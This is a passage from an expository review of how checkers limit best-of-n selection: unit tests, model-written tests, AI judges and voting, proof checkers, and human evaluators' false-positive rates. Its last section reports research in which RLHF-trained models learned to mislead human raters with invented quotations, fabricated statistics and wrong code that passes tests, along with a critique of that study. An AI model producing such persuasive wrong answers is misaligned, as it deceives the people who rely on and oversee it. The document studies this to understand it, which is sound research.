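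Judging by Iyengar's FPRs, one possible reason is that a weak model's wrong programs rarely pass, so false acceptances accumulate slowly. In the 100-task example with C = 1, lowering the success rate on easy tasks from 50% to 10% and the FPR from 5% to 1.5% raises the best n from 4 to 31. The system needs more attempts to solve the easy tasks, and each attempt on a hard task is less likely to produce a false acceptance.

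The size of C relative to B depends on the application, and the study has no data on it. A company that reviews every patch before release may lose only a reviewer's time, while a security hole can cost far more than the patch was worth.

### Newer models and larger tasks

When two models are closer in strength, sampling can close the gap. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) compared models of different sizes from the Qwen2.5-Coder family. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, it used the same design, with the original tests as the checker and held-out tests to judge correctness. On the other two benchmarks, the checker used only some of each problem's tests.

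The small models got eight attempts and the 32-billion-parameter model got one. If several programs passed, the system kept the one the generator had given the highest average word probability. If none passed, it applied the same rule to all eight.

| Model | Attempts | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | LiveCodeBench | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 8 | 87.5% | 74.2% | 19.8% | 58.2% |
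| 7 billion | 8 | 89.4% | 77.8% | 27.5% | 62.7% |
| 14 billion | 8 | 89.5% | 79.4% | 33.9% | 66.3% |
| 32 billion | 1 | 85.1% | 77.9% | 27.1% | 56.6% |

The 7-billion model essentially matched the largest one on MBPP+ and beat it on the other three benchmarks, though by only 0.4 points on LiveCodeBench. It was also 1.3 to 5.9 times as fast on NVIDIA's B200 chips, because they can generate eight answers in parallel in little extra time. The 3-billion model fell short on MBPP+ and LiveCodeBench.

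This comparison gives only the small models a checker, so it shows what a user with limited memory can gain, not how the models compare on equal terms. On HumanEval+, the three smaller models finished within two points of each other. This would be expected if the tests, rather than the models, were limiting the scores, but the experiment does not prove it.

The Qwen2.5-Coder models date from 2024, but the experiments also included the newer Qwen3.6-27B. A version compressed to one bit per weight needed only two to four attempts to match one attempt from the original model on all four benchmarks.

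For larger tasks, the available figures are shares of accepted patches that were wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) summarizes two studies of SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports. One, a manual review, found that 12.75% of 251 patches from a GPT-4 agent were wrong yet passed the tests. The other study covered three systems on SWE-bench Verified and found that an average of 7.8% of the patches that passed were wrong.

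By the cost rule, if 7.8% of the patches that pass the tests are wrong, relying on the tests alone is worthwhile as long as a wrong patch does less than about 12 times as much harm as a correct one does good. If 12.75% are wrong, the limit is about 7 times.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark*, a more recent check, found fewer errors. It asked experienced Python programmers to judge 216 patches that passed the tests but differed from the reference fix. They rejected four (1.85%), one each from Gemini-2.5-Pro, Qwen3-Coder-480B, Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-V3.2. With so few errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to nearly 5%. The tests were also unusually demanding because they came from programming contests, whose organizers write tests to catch wrong programs, whereas the SWE-bench tests come from ordinary software projects.

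*SWE-ABS* (2026) examined 100 agent patches that passed the original SWE-bench Verified tests but failed a stronger set. Of these, 47% failed because of logical errors, and another 35% fixed the main case but missed special ones, much like the HumanEval failures. But for 53 of the 500 tasks, the stronger tests required details specific to the reference fix that a correct alternative could lack, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand. A study that treats extended tests as ground truth can therefore count some correct programs as false acceptances.

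### Tests written by models

Stroebl and colleagues used only tests written by people. A programmer asking for new code usually has no such tests, and the obvious substitute is to have the model write them. Stroebl and colleagues did not study this case, but they noted that each model would then have a different checker, that the tests might reject correct programs, and that this could widen the gap between weak and strong models.

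*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) measured both kinds of error with recent models. Each model wrote test suites from a specification alone. The researchers ran the suites on a correct program by a human and on wrong programs for the same request. The last two columns follow from the reported figures:

| Model that wrote the tests | Suites accepting the correct program | Suites accepting wrong programs | Likelihood ratio |
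|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 55.9% | 87.0% | 0.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 31.5% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 49.2% | 0.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 16.5% | 2.6 |

A ratio below 1 means that passing the tests is evidence against a program. These ratios are rough because the wrong programs came from few projects, seven for Fable 5 and 20 for GLM-5.2. Those were all projects where the model had written a wrong program, probably because it misunderstood the specification. The suites may also have rejected the human's program over details that the specification left open, and a model's own correct programs might pass more often. Even so, none of the four ratios is close to the 171 needed to raise a generator with p = 0.05 to a 90% success rate.

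*TestSuiteBench* (2026) found a different balance of errors. For most of the coding agents it tested, 88% to 96% of the tests were valid. But the suites caught only 38% to 56% of deliberately faulty programs. If the validity figure counts individual tests, the suites could still often reject correct code. A suite of 20 tests that are each valid 95% of the time, independently, accepts a correct program only 36% of the time.

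*Accepted but Wrong* (2026) looked at code that models had repaired after a software library changed, and found that the test writer's skill seemed to matter more than its independence. Wrong repairs got through at about the same rate when one model wrote both the repair and the tests (16.1%) as when two different models did (18.7%), even though a model that misread the notes on the change tended to write tests that agreed with its misreading. Tests by Qwen3-8B, a small model, let through 24% of wrong repairs, while those of a separate test writer let through 7%.

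Developers also use tests to filter programs for training data. Stroebl and colleagues expect false acceptances to limit the quality of this data. Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) call that limit a verification ceiling in *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*.

### Checking each step in mathematics

Unit tests judge finished programs, but a checker can also steer the generator while it is still writing. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied this for math problems in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*. The generator writes several versions of the first step of a solution, a checker scores them, and the system keeps the best b. The generator then writes eight continuations of each one kept, the checker scores those, and the process repeats until there are b complete solutions.

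The team compared this search with drawing b complete solutions independently, using Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as generators. One type of checker estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to the right answer, and the other judged whether each step was correct. The team measured the coverage of the b solutions.

Search was better at small budgets and worse at large ones, with both generators, both checkers and both benchmarks. On GSM8K, search with the step-by-step checker was more than 20 points ahead with a single solution, but it was behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, search with the other checker fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32. The comparison even favours search, because search writes about eight times as many steps for each complete solution.

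The losses were larger on harder problems. With 32 solutions per problem, DeepSeekMath with the checker that estimates the chance of success lost 3 points on the easiest MATH problems and 24 on the hardest. When the team left the hardest level out of the training data, the loss on that level grew to 33 points.

These losses come from false rejections, not from the false acceptances that set the ceiling for unit tests. The team traced the failed searches and found that in 77% to 89% of them, the checker had at some step discarded every promising partial solution, meaning every one that led to the right answer in at least one of several attempts to complete it. In best-of-n selection, a false rejection loses one sample, which the next draw can replace, but in search it also removes everything the generator could have written from that point on.

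The study measured coverage, which in effect assumes that a perfect checker picks the final answer. With an imperfect checker, independent sampling would lose some of its advantage at 32 solutions, because a checker that cannot recognize good partial solutions may not recognize good complete ones either.

Choosing survivors at random, with better chances for higher scores, worked better than always keeping the top-scoring ones. When the choice still followed the scores closely, the share of selection rounds in which a promising partial solution survived rose by 2 to 3 percentage points on GSM8K and MATH. On the hardest problems, a difficulty level left out of training, it rose by 5 points under the same setting and by 11 when the choice was almost random.

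## Better and repeated checks

The ceiling depends on the generator's odds of being right and on the checker's likelihood ratio. If the generator can't be changed, only a higher likelihood ratio can raise the ceiling, and the obvious way to get one is to check each answer more than once.

### Two checks instead of one

In the running example, p = 0.05, the TPR is 90% and the FPR is 10%. We can add a second checker with the same error rates and accept an answer only if both checkers accept it. If they make their mistakes independently, both accept a right answer 81% of the time and a wrong one 1% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 9 × 9 = 81, and the ceiling rises from 32% to 81%.

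The stricter rule needs more samples because the pair accepts only 5% of all answers, compared with 14% for a single checker. With two samples, the single checker is slightly more likely to yield a correct answer (8.4% against 7.9%), but with ten samples the pair is more likely to (33% against 25%).

If the second checker makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it accepts exactly the same answers, and the ceiling stays at 32%. Real pairs lie somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of wrong answers fool every checker, and the other wrong answers pass each check independently, at a rate that keeps each checker's FPR at 10%. The ceilings, calculated from the formula, are:

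| Checks that must all accept | Ceiling, independent mistakes | Ceiling, 2% of wrong answers fool every checker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 32% |
| 2 | 81% | 62% |
| 3 | 97% | 65% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 63% |

In the last column, a fourth check makes the result worse because it rejects another tenth of the right answers, and almost all the wrong answers left are ones that no check catches. Even if the checkers never rejected a right answer, the ratio here could not exceed 50, which gives a ceiling of 72%. Ensembles of reward models have the same kind of limit when their members share errors.

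*Best-of-Evidence* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version. Quality is measured from 0 to 1, and I is the information (in nats) that extra checks give about the candidates' quality, beyond what the system already knows. Under a mild assumption about how quality varies, the extra checks can raise the expected quality of the answer picked from a fixed pool by at most √(I/2). A check that repeats an earlier one has I = 0 and adds nothing, while one that provides 0.02 nats can add at most 10 percentage points. The information also has to distinguish between the leading candidates. If they all make the same claim, confirming it doesn't change the choice.

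### When a majority vote lowers the ceiling

The usual rule with AI judges is to accept an answer if most calls accept it. Iyengar models this by giving each answer its own probability q that a single call accepts it. As the number of calls grows, a majority accepts almost every answer with q above one half and almost none with q below it, so voting makes the more likely verdict on each answer nearly certain.

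Suppose each call to a judge independently accepts a right answer with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.6, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. A majority vote of nine calls accepts 99.9% of right answers and 73% of wrong ones, which lowers the ratio to 1.4, and with enough calls the majority accepts almost everything. If the judge accepted wrong answers with probability 0.4, nine calls would raise the ratio from 2.3 to 3.7, and with enough calls the majority would make almost no mistakes.

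Let T₁ and F₁ be the TPR and FPR of one call, and T_k and F_k those of a majority of k calls. Iyengar proves that k calls lower the ceiling, compared with one, exactly when

F_k/F₁ > T_k/T₁

Voting does harm when it multiplies wrong acceptances by more than it multiplies right ones, so a rise in the FPR alone is not enough. If each answer's q is either 0 or 1, every call on an answer gives the same verdict, and voting changes nothing.

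The problem in the 0.6 example comes partly from the majority rule. Requiring all nine calls to accept would give a ratio of 1.5⁹, or about 38, though only 39% of right answers would pass. This calculation assumes that every wrong answer has the same q. Wrong answers that the judge always accepts would pass a unanimous vote as easily as a majority vote.

Iyengar tested the condition on stored verdicts from eight AI judges of answers by Llama-3.1-70B, with each call picking one judge at random. On MATH500, going from one call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance rate from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers and from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong ones, so the likelihood ratio fell from 1.84 to 1.79. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Nine calls lowered the ceiling on 61% of the problems, but the average ceiling barely changed, and measured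 success changed by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

The same procedure helped on GPQA, where nine calls cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter and raised the rate for right answers by 7%. The average ceiling rose from 57% to 64%, and success rose by 1.2 points with 4 samples, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The judges presumably differed in which wrong answers they accepted on GPQA, whereas on MATH500 they tended to accept the same ones.

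Judge calls also use money that could buy more answers. When Iyengar priced each call the same as a new answer, a fixed rule of nine calls scored 3.8 points below the best plan for the budget on GPQA, and a fixed rule of one call scored 2.6 points below it. On MATH500 the losses were 1.7 and 0.1 points. A developer can't tell in advance how many calls suit a task, but can find out with a small labelled trial.

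### Weighting checkers without an answer key

Averaging the scores of several checkers gives a bad checker as much weight as a good one. With an answer key, a developer could measure each checker's accuracy and weight its scores accordingly. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) estimates the weights without a key, from how often the checkers agree with one another.

A small example shows why agreement rates are enough to work out the checkers' accuracies. Three checkers make independent mistakes, and each is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. Checkers A and B agree on 74% of answers, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. Accuracies of 90% for A, 80% for B and 70% for C produce these figures. For instance, A and B are both right on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of answers and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. The only other solution is 10%, 20% and 30%, which the method rules out by assuming that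 most checkers are better than chance.

If two checkers share mistakes, they agree more often, and the calculation overrates both. Much of FUSE deals with this problem. For each question it works as follows:

1. It turns every checker's scores into accept-or-reject verdicts, choosing the cut-offs that make the verdicts look as independent as possible. Independence forces certain ratios between the checkers' joint variations to be equal, so FUSE can measure violations without knowing which answers are right.
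2. From the pattern of agreement among the verdicts, it estimates each checker's TPR and FPR, along with the share of answers that are right.
3. For every group of three checkers, it computes the probability that each answer is right given their verdicts, and averages over the groups. These averages serve as provisional labels for fitting a weighted combination of the original scores. The answer with the highest combined score wins.

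Lee and colleagues used 100 answers per question from two Llama models, with up to 33 checkers, and 50 per question from Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, with seven checkers:

| Test and generator | One answer | Plain average of checkers | FUSE | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Llama 70B | 42.9% | 60.1% | 66.8% | 81.0% |
| GPQA, Llama 8B | 28.3% | 37.8% | 40.5% | 95.2% |
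| MATH500, Llama 8B | 49.9% | 75.2% | 83.9% | 99.2% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3 Pro | 52.1% | 51.4% | 54.3% | 100% |

Coverage on Humanity's Last Exam is 100% because the team had dropped the questions that no sampled answer got right. On the remaining questions, plain averaging did worse than picking at random, and FUSE recovered only about 2 of the 48 points available. On a set of olympiad problems, the nine checkers were about equally good and made nearly independent mistakes, so there was nothing to gain from unequal weights, and FUSE tied with plain averaging at 63.8%.

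On GPQA, FUSE captured 63% of the possible gain with the larger Llama and 18% with the smaller one. A hundred varied guesses at a multiple-choice question nearly always include the right letter, so many of the smaller model's right answers are probably lucky, with poor reasoning that makes them hard for a checker to recognise.

### Finer scores and split criteria

A single judge can also give more information per call. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of tied scores. When a judge rated pairs of attempts on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, 27% of the comparisons were ties.

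Kwok and colleagues show the judge a task and two attempts, and ask it to score each attempt on a 20-step scale. They average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, whereas an ordinary judge reports only its most likely score. If the probability is split about evenly between 17 and 18, the result is about 17.5. They also repeat the call several times and replace the vague question "is this correct?" with three questions, which ask whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether the output has the right format, and whether the logs are free of errors.

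In one task, an agent had to speed up a slow database query. Two attempts produced a faster query, but in only one did the agent check that it returned the same results as the original. Over 100 runs, an ordinary judge with a 5-point scale gave both the same score 88 times. Averaging over the same five points ranked the correct attempt higher 69 times and lower 31 times. With a 20-point scale, averaging ranked it higher 77 times and lower 23 times.

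Across many tasks, the team measured how often a successful attempt outscored a failed attempt at the same task. Using the probabilities of 20 scores instead of one raised the rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Going from one call to 16 raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, with smaller gains as calls were added. Repeated calls average out random noise but do not remove the judge's consistent errors. Each of the three criteria alone gave 75% to 76%, and together they gave 78.3%.

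To choose among more than two attempts, the system first arranges them in a random ring and compares each with its two neighbours. Each attempt is placed first in one comparison and second in the other, because judges can favour a position. The system then compares all the attempts with the few that did best in the ring, and submits the attempt with the highest average.

With GPT-5.5 as the generator and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, selecting from five attempts per task raised success on Terminal-Bench from 83.1% to 86.5%. Perfect selection would have reached 92.1%. On SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt from each of three models, selection solved 78.2% of the tasks, compared with 76.1% for the average attempt and 84.4% for perfect selection. The best of the three models solved 76.8% alone, so selection would have gained 1.4 points for a user who already knew which model was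 best.

### Looking for errors in a proof

When human experts review the answers that a checker accepts, accepting a wrong proof wastes an expert's time, but rejecting a rare correct one may lose a discovery. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, therefore cap the share of correct solutions that the checker may reject, for instance at 5%, and then try to reject as many wrong solutions as possible.

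Simply asking a judge many times did not get far. The share of wrong solutions rejected levelled off well before 64 votes, whatever the cap. Their method, OSVerify, splits the job between two kinds of call:

1. A proposer looks for possible errors in the whole solution, then in each half, then in each quarter, always with the full text in view.
2. A validator receives one alleged error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to sink the solution. It does this 16 times for each allegation.
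3. The solution's score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any single allegation received. The system rejects the solution if the score reaches a threshold.

The reasoning is that confirming a specific error is easier than finding one. With the open model gpt-oss-120b, and a cap of 5% on rejected correct solutions, these were the shares of wrong solutions rejected:

| Benchmark | Voting, 16 judgments | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
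|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100 (university competition) | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (competition) | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| FirstProof-Eval (research problems) | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The Putnam results probably overstate how well the method works. The correct solutions were official ones written by people, while the wrong ones came from AI models, so differences in style could help tell them apart. Training on similar Putnam data helped far more on that benchmark than on FirstProof-Eval. The team also chose each threshold using the test labels, and a threshold fixed in advance would do somewhat worse.

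On the research problems, OSVerify without training has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, compared with 1.5 for voting. If one solution in a hundred were correct, experts would read about 45 solutions for every correct one they found using OSVerify, compared with 68 using voting. That is a useful reduction, but the experts would still do most of the checking.

Using stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints it checked, and experts confirmed the mistakes. The main results still held after the mistakes were corrected. OSVerify was also the checker when an AI system proved three open conjectures connected with the Langlands program, a set of conjectures linking number theory to other fields. Human experts confirmed the proofs.

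### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker such as Lean never accepts a faulty proof, so the ceiling is 100% for any generator that sometimes finds a correct one. The remaining errors are in the theorem statements. For example, any conclusion holds for "every natural number n below zero" because no such number exists, so Lean will accept a proof that doesn't address the intended question.

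Lean can accept a valid proof of a misstated problem. This matters most when the generator writes the statement as well as the proof. If two of 1,000 attempts state the problem faithfully and prove it, and ten prove an easier, misstated version, Lean accepts all twelve. Ten of the 998 attempts that fail to answer the original question pass, so the false positive rate is 1% and the precision is 17%. If a person sets the statement beforehand and the generator writes only the proof, the generator can't substitute an easier problem.

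Some formal statements are short enough for a person to check. One example is the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in the November 2026 Lean proof made with Claude, which Mowshowitz (2026) mentioned in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* but had not yet covered. The hypothesis says that every non-trivial zero of the Riemann zeta function has real part one half. To trust the proof, a mathematician has to check that the formal sentence and the definitions behind it mean this, which is much less work than following the argument. The same check is much harder for a large program, whose specification can run to many pages.

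### Judging research proposals

Nobody has a formal standard for which research is worth doing, so the only available reference is the opinion of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI judges share that opinion. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and about which the researchers were strongly confident.

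Other researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general agentic benchmarks. Each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the test can't rank the models.

If judges made independent mistakes, a majority vote of 13 judges who were each right 60% of the time would be right 77% of the time. This is unlikely to work here because the judges seem to share a bias, which voting cannot remove. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same research question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. On 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time.

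The human labels are uncertain. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, which means much of the 77% comes from talking cases over and discarding doubtful ones. One reader of the LessWrong post on *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark may therefore measure quick impressions more than what a careful reviewer could do.

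A wider study, *IdeaTaste* (2026), compared more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with what human researchers in the same areas went on to do. The agents' proposals matched human papers much more often on problems and motivations than on concrete approaches. This measures AI's taste in generating ideas, so it leaves open whether a model could pick out the better approach if someone else proposed it.

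## How well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones

Outside benchmarks, the checker is often a person who reads a model's answer and decides whether to rely on it. That person has a TPR and an FPR like any other checker. A student who keeps asking a chatbot until an answer looks right is doing accept-or-reject selection, so the precision of the student's judgment limits how often the final answer is right.

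To measure the two rates, researchers show people AI answers that the researchers know are right or wrong, and count how often people accept the right ones and how often they accept the wrong ones. Many studies report average accuracy instead, but their published figures are often enough to work out the two rates.

### Sensitivity and bias

People may accept wrong answers because they can't tell them from right ones, or because they accept nearly everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people detect signals in noise, measures these two causes separately.

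The theory supposes that each answer gives the reader an impression of how right it is. Impressions of right answers follow one bell curve, and impressions of wrong answers follow another of the same width, lower on the scale. The reader accepts every answer whose impression clears a personal cut-off. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the height of the cut-off above the midpoint between the averages, so a lenient reader has a negative c. Both follow from the two rates:

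d′ = z(TPR) − z(FPR)

c = −½ × (z(TPR) + z(FPR))

The function z turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

A reader who accepts 84% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones has a d′ of 2 and no bias (c = 0). A reader who accepts 97.7% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones also has a d′ of 2, but a c of −1. The two are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the first is more cautious and has a likelihood ratio of 5.3, compared with 2.0 for the second. Best-of-n selection therefore has a higher accuracy ceiling with the first reader.

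### From counts to a likelihood ratio

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recruited 162 people online to check facts that a model had extracted from three popular-science articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place and what it found. The model's own answers were all correct, so the team prompted it for plausible wrong ones and made 30% of the displayed answers wrong. One group of 54 people could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and the third saw only an AI-written explanation of the answer.

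People with the full article judged 85.7% of answers correctly and accepted 71.5% of them. Take 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right and 300 wrong, and let x be the right answers accepted and y the wrong ones accepted. Then x + y = 715, and x + (300 − y) = 857, since a correct judgment is either accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Adding the equations gives x = 636, which leaves y = 79. The TPR is 636/700, or 91%, the FPR is 79/300, or 26%, and the likelihood ratio is 3.5. The same steps for all three groups give this table, where the ceilings are for a generator with p = 20%:

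| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Right answers accepted, of 700 | 636 | 589 | 686 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 300 | 79 | 58 | 179 |
| TPR | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| FPR | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3.5 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Bias (c) | −0.35 | −0.07 | −1.15 |
| Ceiling if p = 20% | 46% | 52% | 29% |

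The three accuracies are close, and their differences are not statistically significant. They are close because 70% of the answers were right, so readers who accept answers too readily still score well. If only 20% had been right, the same true and false positive rates would give an accuracy of 81% with passages and 52% with explanations. Selection from a weak generator is closer to the 20% case, so it depends heavily on the false positive rate, which was three times as high with explanations as with passages.

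Explanations did save time. People took 25 seconds per correct judgment with an explanation, 33 with passages and 46 with the article. They were about equally confident in all three groups, at 4.1 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, so their confidence did not drop when they missed more errors.

The nearly equal d′ values suggest that explanations made people more lenient without making them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. That conclusion depends on the bell curves, because each group supplies only one point on its ROC curve. If the curves are right, a reader with explanations could become strict enough to accept only 1% of wrong answers and still accept 31% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of 31. But perhaps 60% of the wrong answers came with an explanation that made them look exactly like right ones. Then the ratio could never exceed 1.7, however strict the reader was. Convincing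 wrong answers limit top-score selection in the same way.

I think the second account is at least as plausible here, since this group had no article to check against. The team prompted the explainer to justify every answer, although it sometimes argued against a wrong one. If people simply followed the explanation, their false positive rate largely reflected how often the explainer defended wrong answers.

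### When an explanation helps

Explanations can also help people tell right AI answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), eighty people each answered ten logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from an AI that was right on six of them. Those who saw only the AI's answer agreed with it 62.5% of the time when it was right, and found the right answer themselves 27.5% of the time when it was wrong. With an AI-written explanation, these figures rose to 89.2% and 47.5%. Overall accuracy with the explanation was 72.5%, and this was the only condition in which people did better than the AI's 60%.

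The FPR is at most one minus the second figure, because a person can reject the AI's wrong answer and pick another wrong one. With explanations, the FPR is therefore at most 52.5%, and the likelihood ratio is at least 1.7.

The same team ran a similar test on Raven's matrices, visual puzzles in which the solver infers the missing panel of a pattern. People who saw AI explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's errors, the lowest rate of any format, while those who saw the AI's probabilities for each option corrected 37.5%. With 20 people per group and four wrong AI answers per person, these differences fell just short of statistical significance. In a separate experiment with 27 people, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. When people also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but they were more confident.

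These results fit together if explanations help readers who can test them. An LSAT question contains everything needed to follow the argument and find the faulty step. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture, and readers in the study by Irons and colleagues had only the explanation. This is my interpretation, and the experiments differ in many other ways, including the models and the people.

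Another popular remedy is to show people the model's uncertainty. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, four right and four wrong. Some people saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw doubtful words shaded red. Shading words made people agree with the AI more often. Scores for each step made them do less checking of their own, such as searching the web. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy. The scores came from the model itself, which often assigns high confidence to wrong answers.

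### Whether written reasoning exposes an error

Long answers to mathematics problems include the reasoning, which should make mistakes easier to find. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) define error verifiability as the degree to which a justification helps a reader judge whether the answer is right. They tested it with 19 university students on 40 competition-style problems from MATH, half of them with wrong answers. The students had up to four minutes per problem and no scratch paper or calculator.

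The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly when they saw only the final answer, and 80.9% when they could also read the model's reasoning. Each figure comes from about 150 judgments, so the gap is about four judgments and could easily be chance, but the reasoning did not visibly help these students.

The averages also barely constrain the ceiling. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, an accuracy of 83.6% means only that TPR exceeds FPR by 67 percentage points. A student with that accuracy could accept every right answer and 33% of wrong ones, for a likelihood ratio of 3, or accept 67% of right answers and no wrong ones, for an infinite ratio and a ceiling of 100%.

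For larger comparisons, the team replaced the students with three small AI models, whose verdicts agreed moderately well with the students' (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The score is the raters' average accuracy across four equally weighted groups, defined by whether the answer was right and whether a rater had judged it correctly from the answer alone. Across seven generators and five benchmarks, the most accurate generators tended to score lowest, mainly because raters missed more of their errors. This matches Iyengar's finding that wrong programs from stronger generators pass tests more often.

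Rewriting the reasoning in a clearer style made little consistent difference. Giving the rewriting model several other answers to the same question and telling it to point out where they disagreed worked better. For one generator, Tulu 3.1 8B, this raised the share of errors that raters caught on GSM8K from 42% to 61%, counting only errors they had missed when they saw the answer alone. Extra samples can therefore make the checker better as well as giving it more to choose from. On factual questions this method did not work consistently, but having a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones helped.

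Selecting an answer before a person sees it can make the remaining errors harder to catch. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B generated five answers to each MATH problem and selected the one it rated most likely to be correct. Accuracy rose from 43% to 47%, but the verifiability score fell from 0.76 to 0.71. For two other generators, the score rose slightly.

### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train chatbots to earn high scores from a reward model, which is trained on human judgments (reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF). If people sometimes approve wrong answers, this training may teach the chatbot to write the kinds of wrong answers people approve. A reader's false positive rate (FPR) on the chatbot's answers would then rise, even though the reader has not changed.

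In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well people judge AI answers, using 35 people experienced in reading tasks and ten students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge which of two answers to a question about a long story was right, given the model's argument for one of them. The programmers had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. Both groups judged answers from a model before and after RLHF, without knowing which version had produced them.

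RLHF raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how often the models were right. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers (the FPR) on problems the models got wrong both before and after RLHF. The last column is 1/FPR, the highest likelihood ratio possible at that FPR, which a person reaches only by accepting every right answer.

| Task and training signal | FPR before | FPR after | Highest possible likelihood ratio |
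|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, judgments on the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% | 2.4, then 1.5 |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 2.1, then 1.4 |
| Programming, two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 3.4, then 2.1 |

After the model was trained with RLHF, readers accepted more than 50% of its wrong answers to the story questions, which is worse than if they had ignored the argument and guessed between the two options.

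The ceiling falls if the FPR grows by a larger factor than the TPR. Higher approval alone does not lower it, because training may also make right answers more convincing. In the three experiments, the FPR grew by factors of 1.5 to 1.6. If people already accepted more than two thirds of the right answers before training, the TPR could not have grown that much without passing 100%, so the ceiling fell in all three.

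The trained models defended wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics, and contradicted themselves less often. Their wrong programs were harder to read and often passed all of the three to five tests that a programmer wrote. Models trained on true correctness instead misled people far less often, so the imperfect reward caused most of the effect.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later inspected the code and questioned whether the experiment represents ordinary RLHF. Their critique, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), reports that the training code cut the stories so short that in about 86% to 88% of cases the model lacked the information to answer. The reward model was not given the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true. When the model being trained could not find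 the right answer, it could learn little except how to persuade.

The critics then trained a newer model, Llama 3.1, with the full stories and the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose with it. With the stories cut short and hidden from the reward model, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The original pattern therefore also depended on the older model or on other details. The critics did not repeat the human judgments, the programming experiment or the version trained on judgments of the same task. They found that text was also cut off in the programming experiment, but less severely, affecting about a third of the problem statements.

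The original team defended the design in a reply published with Chandna, Fluri and Carroll's *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong. They argued that many companies also truncate text in training, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

I think the critics are right about the general claim, but the human measurements are still useful for a narrower one. Training against a judge that cannot check facts can produce wrong answers that people accept more than half the time. No one has measured in people how large the effect is when the judge can check facts.

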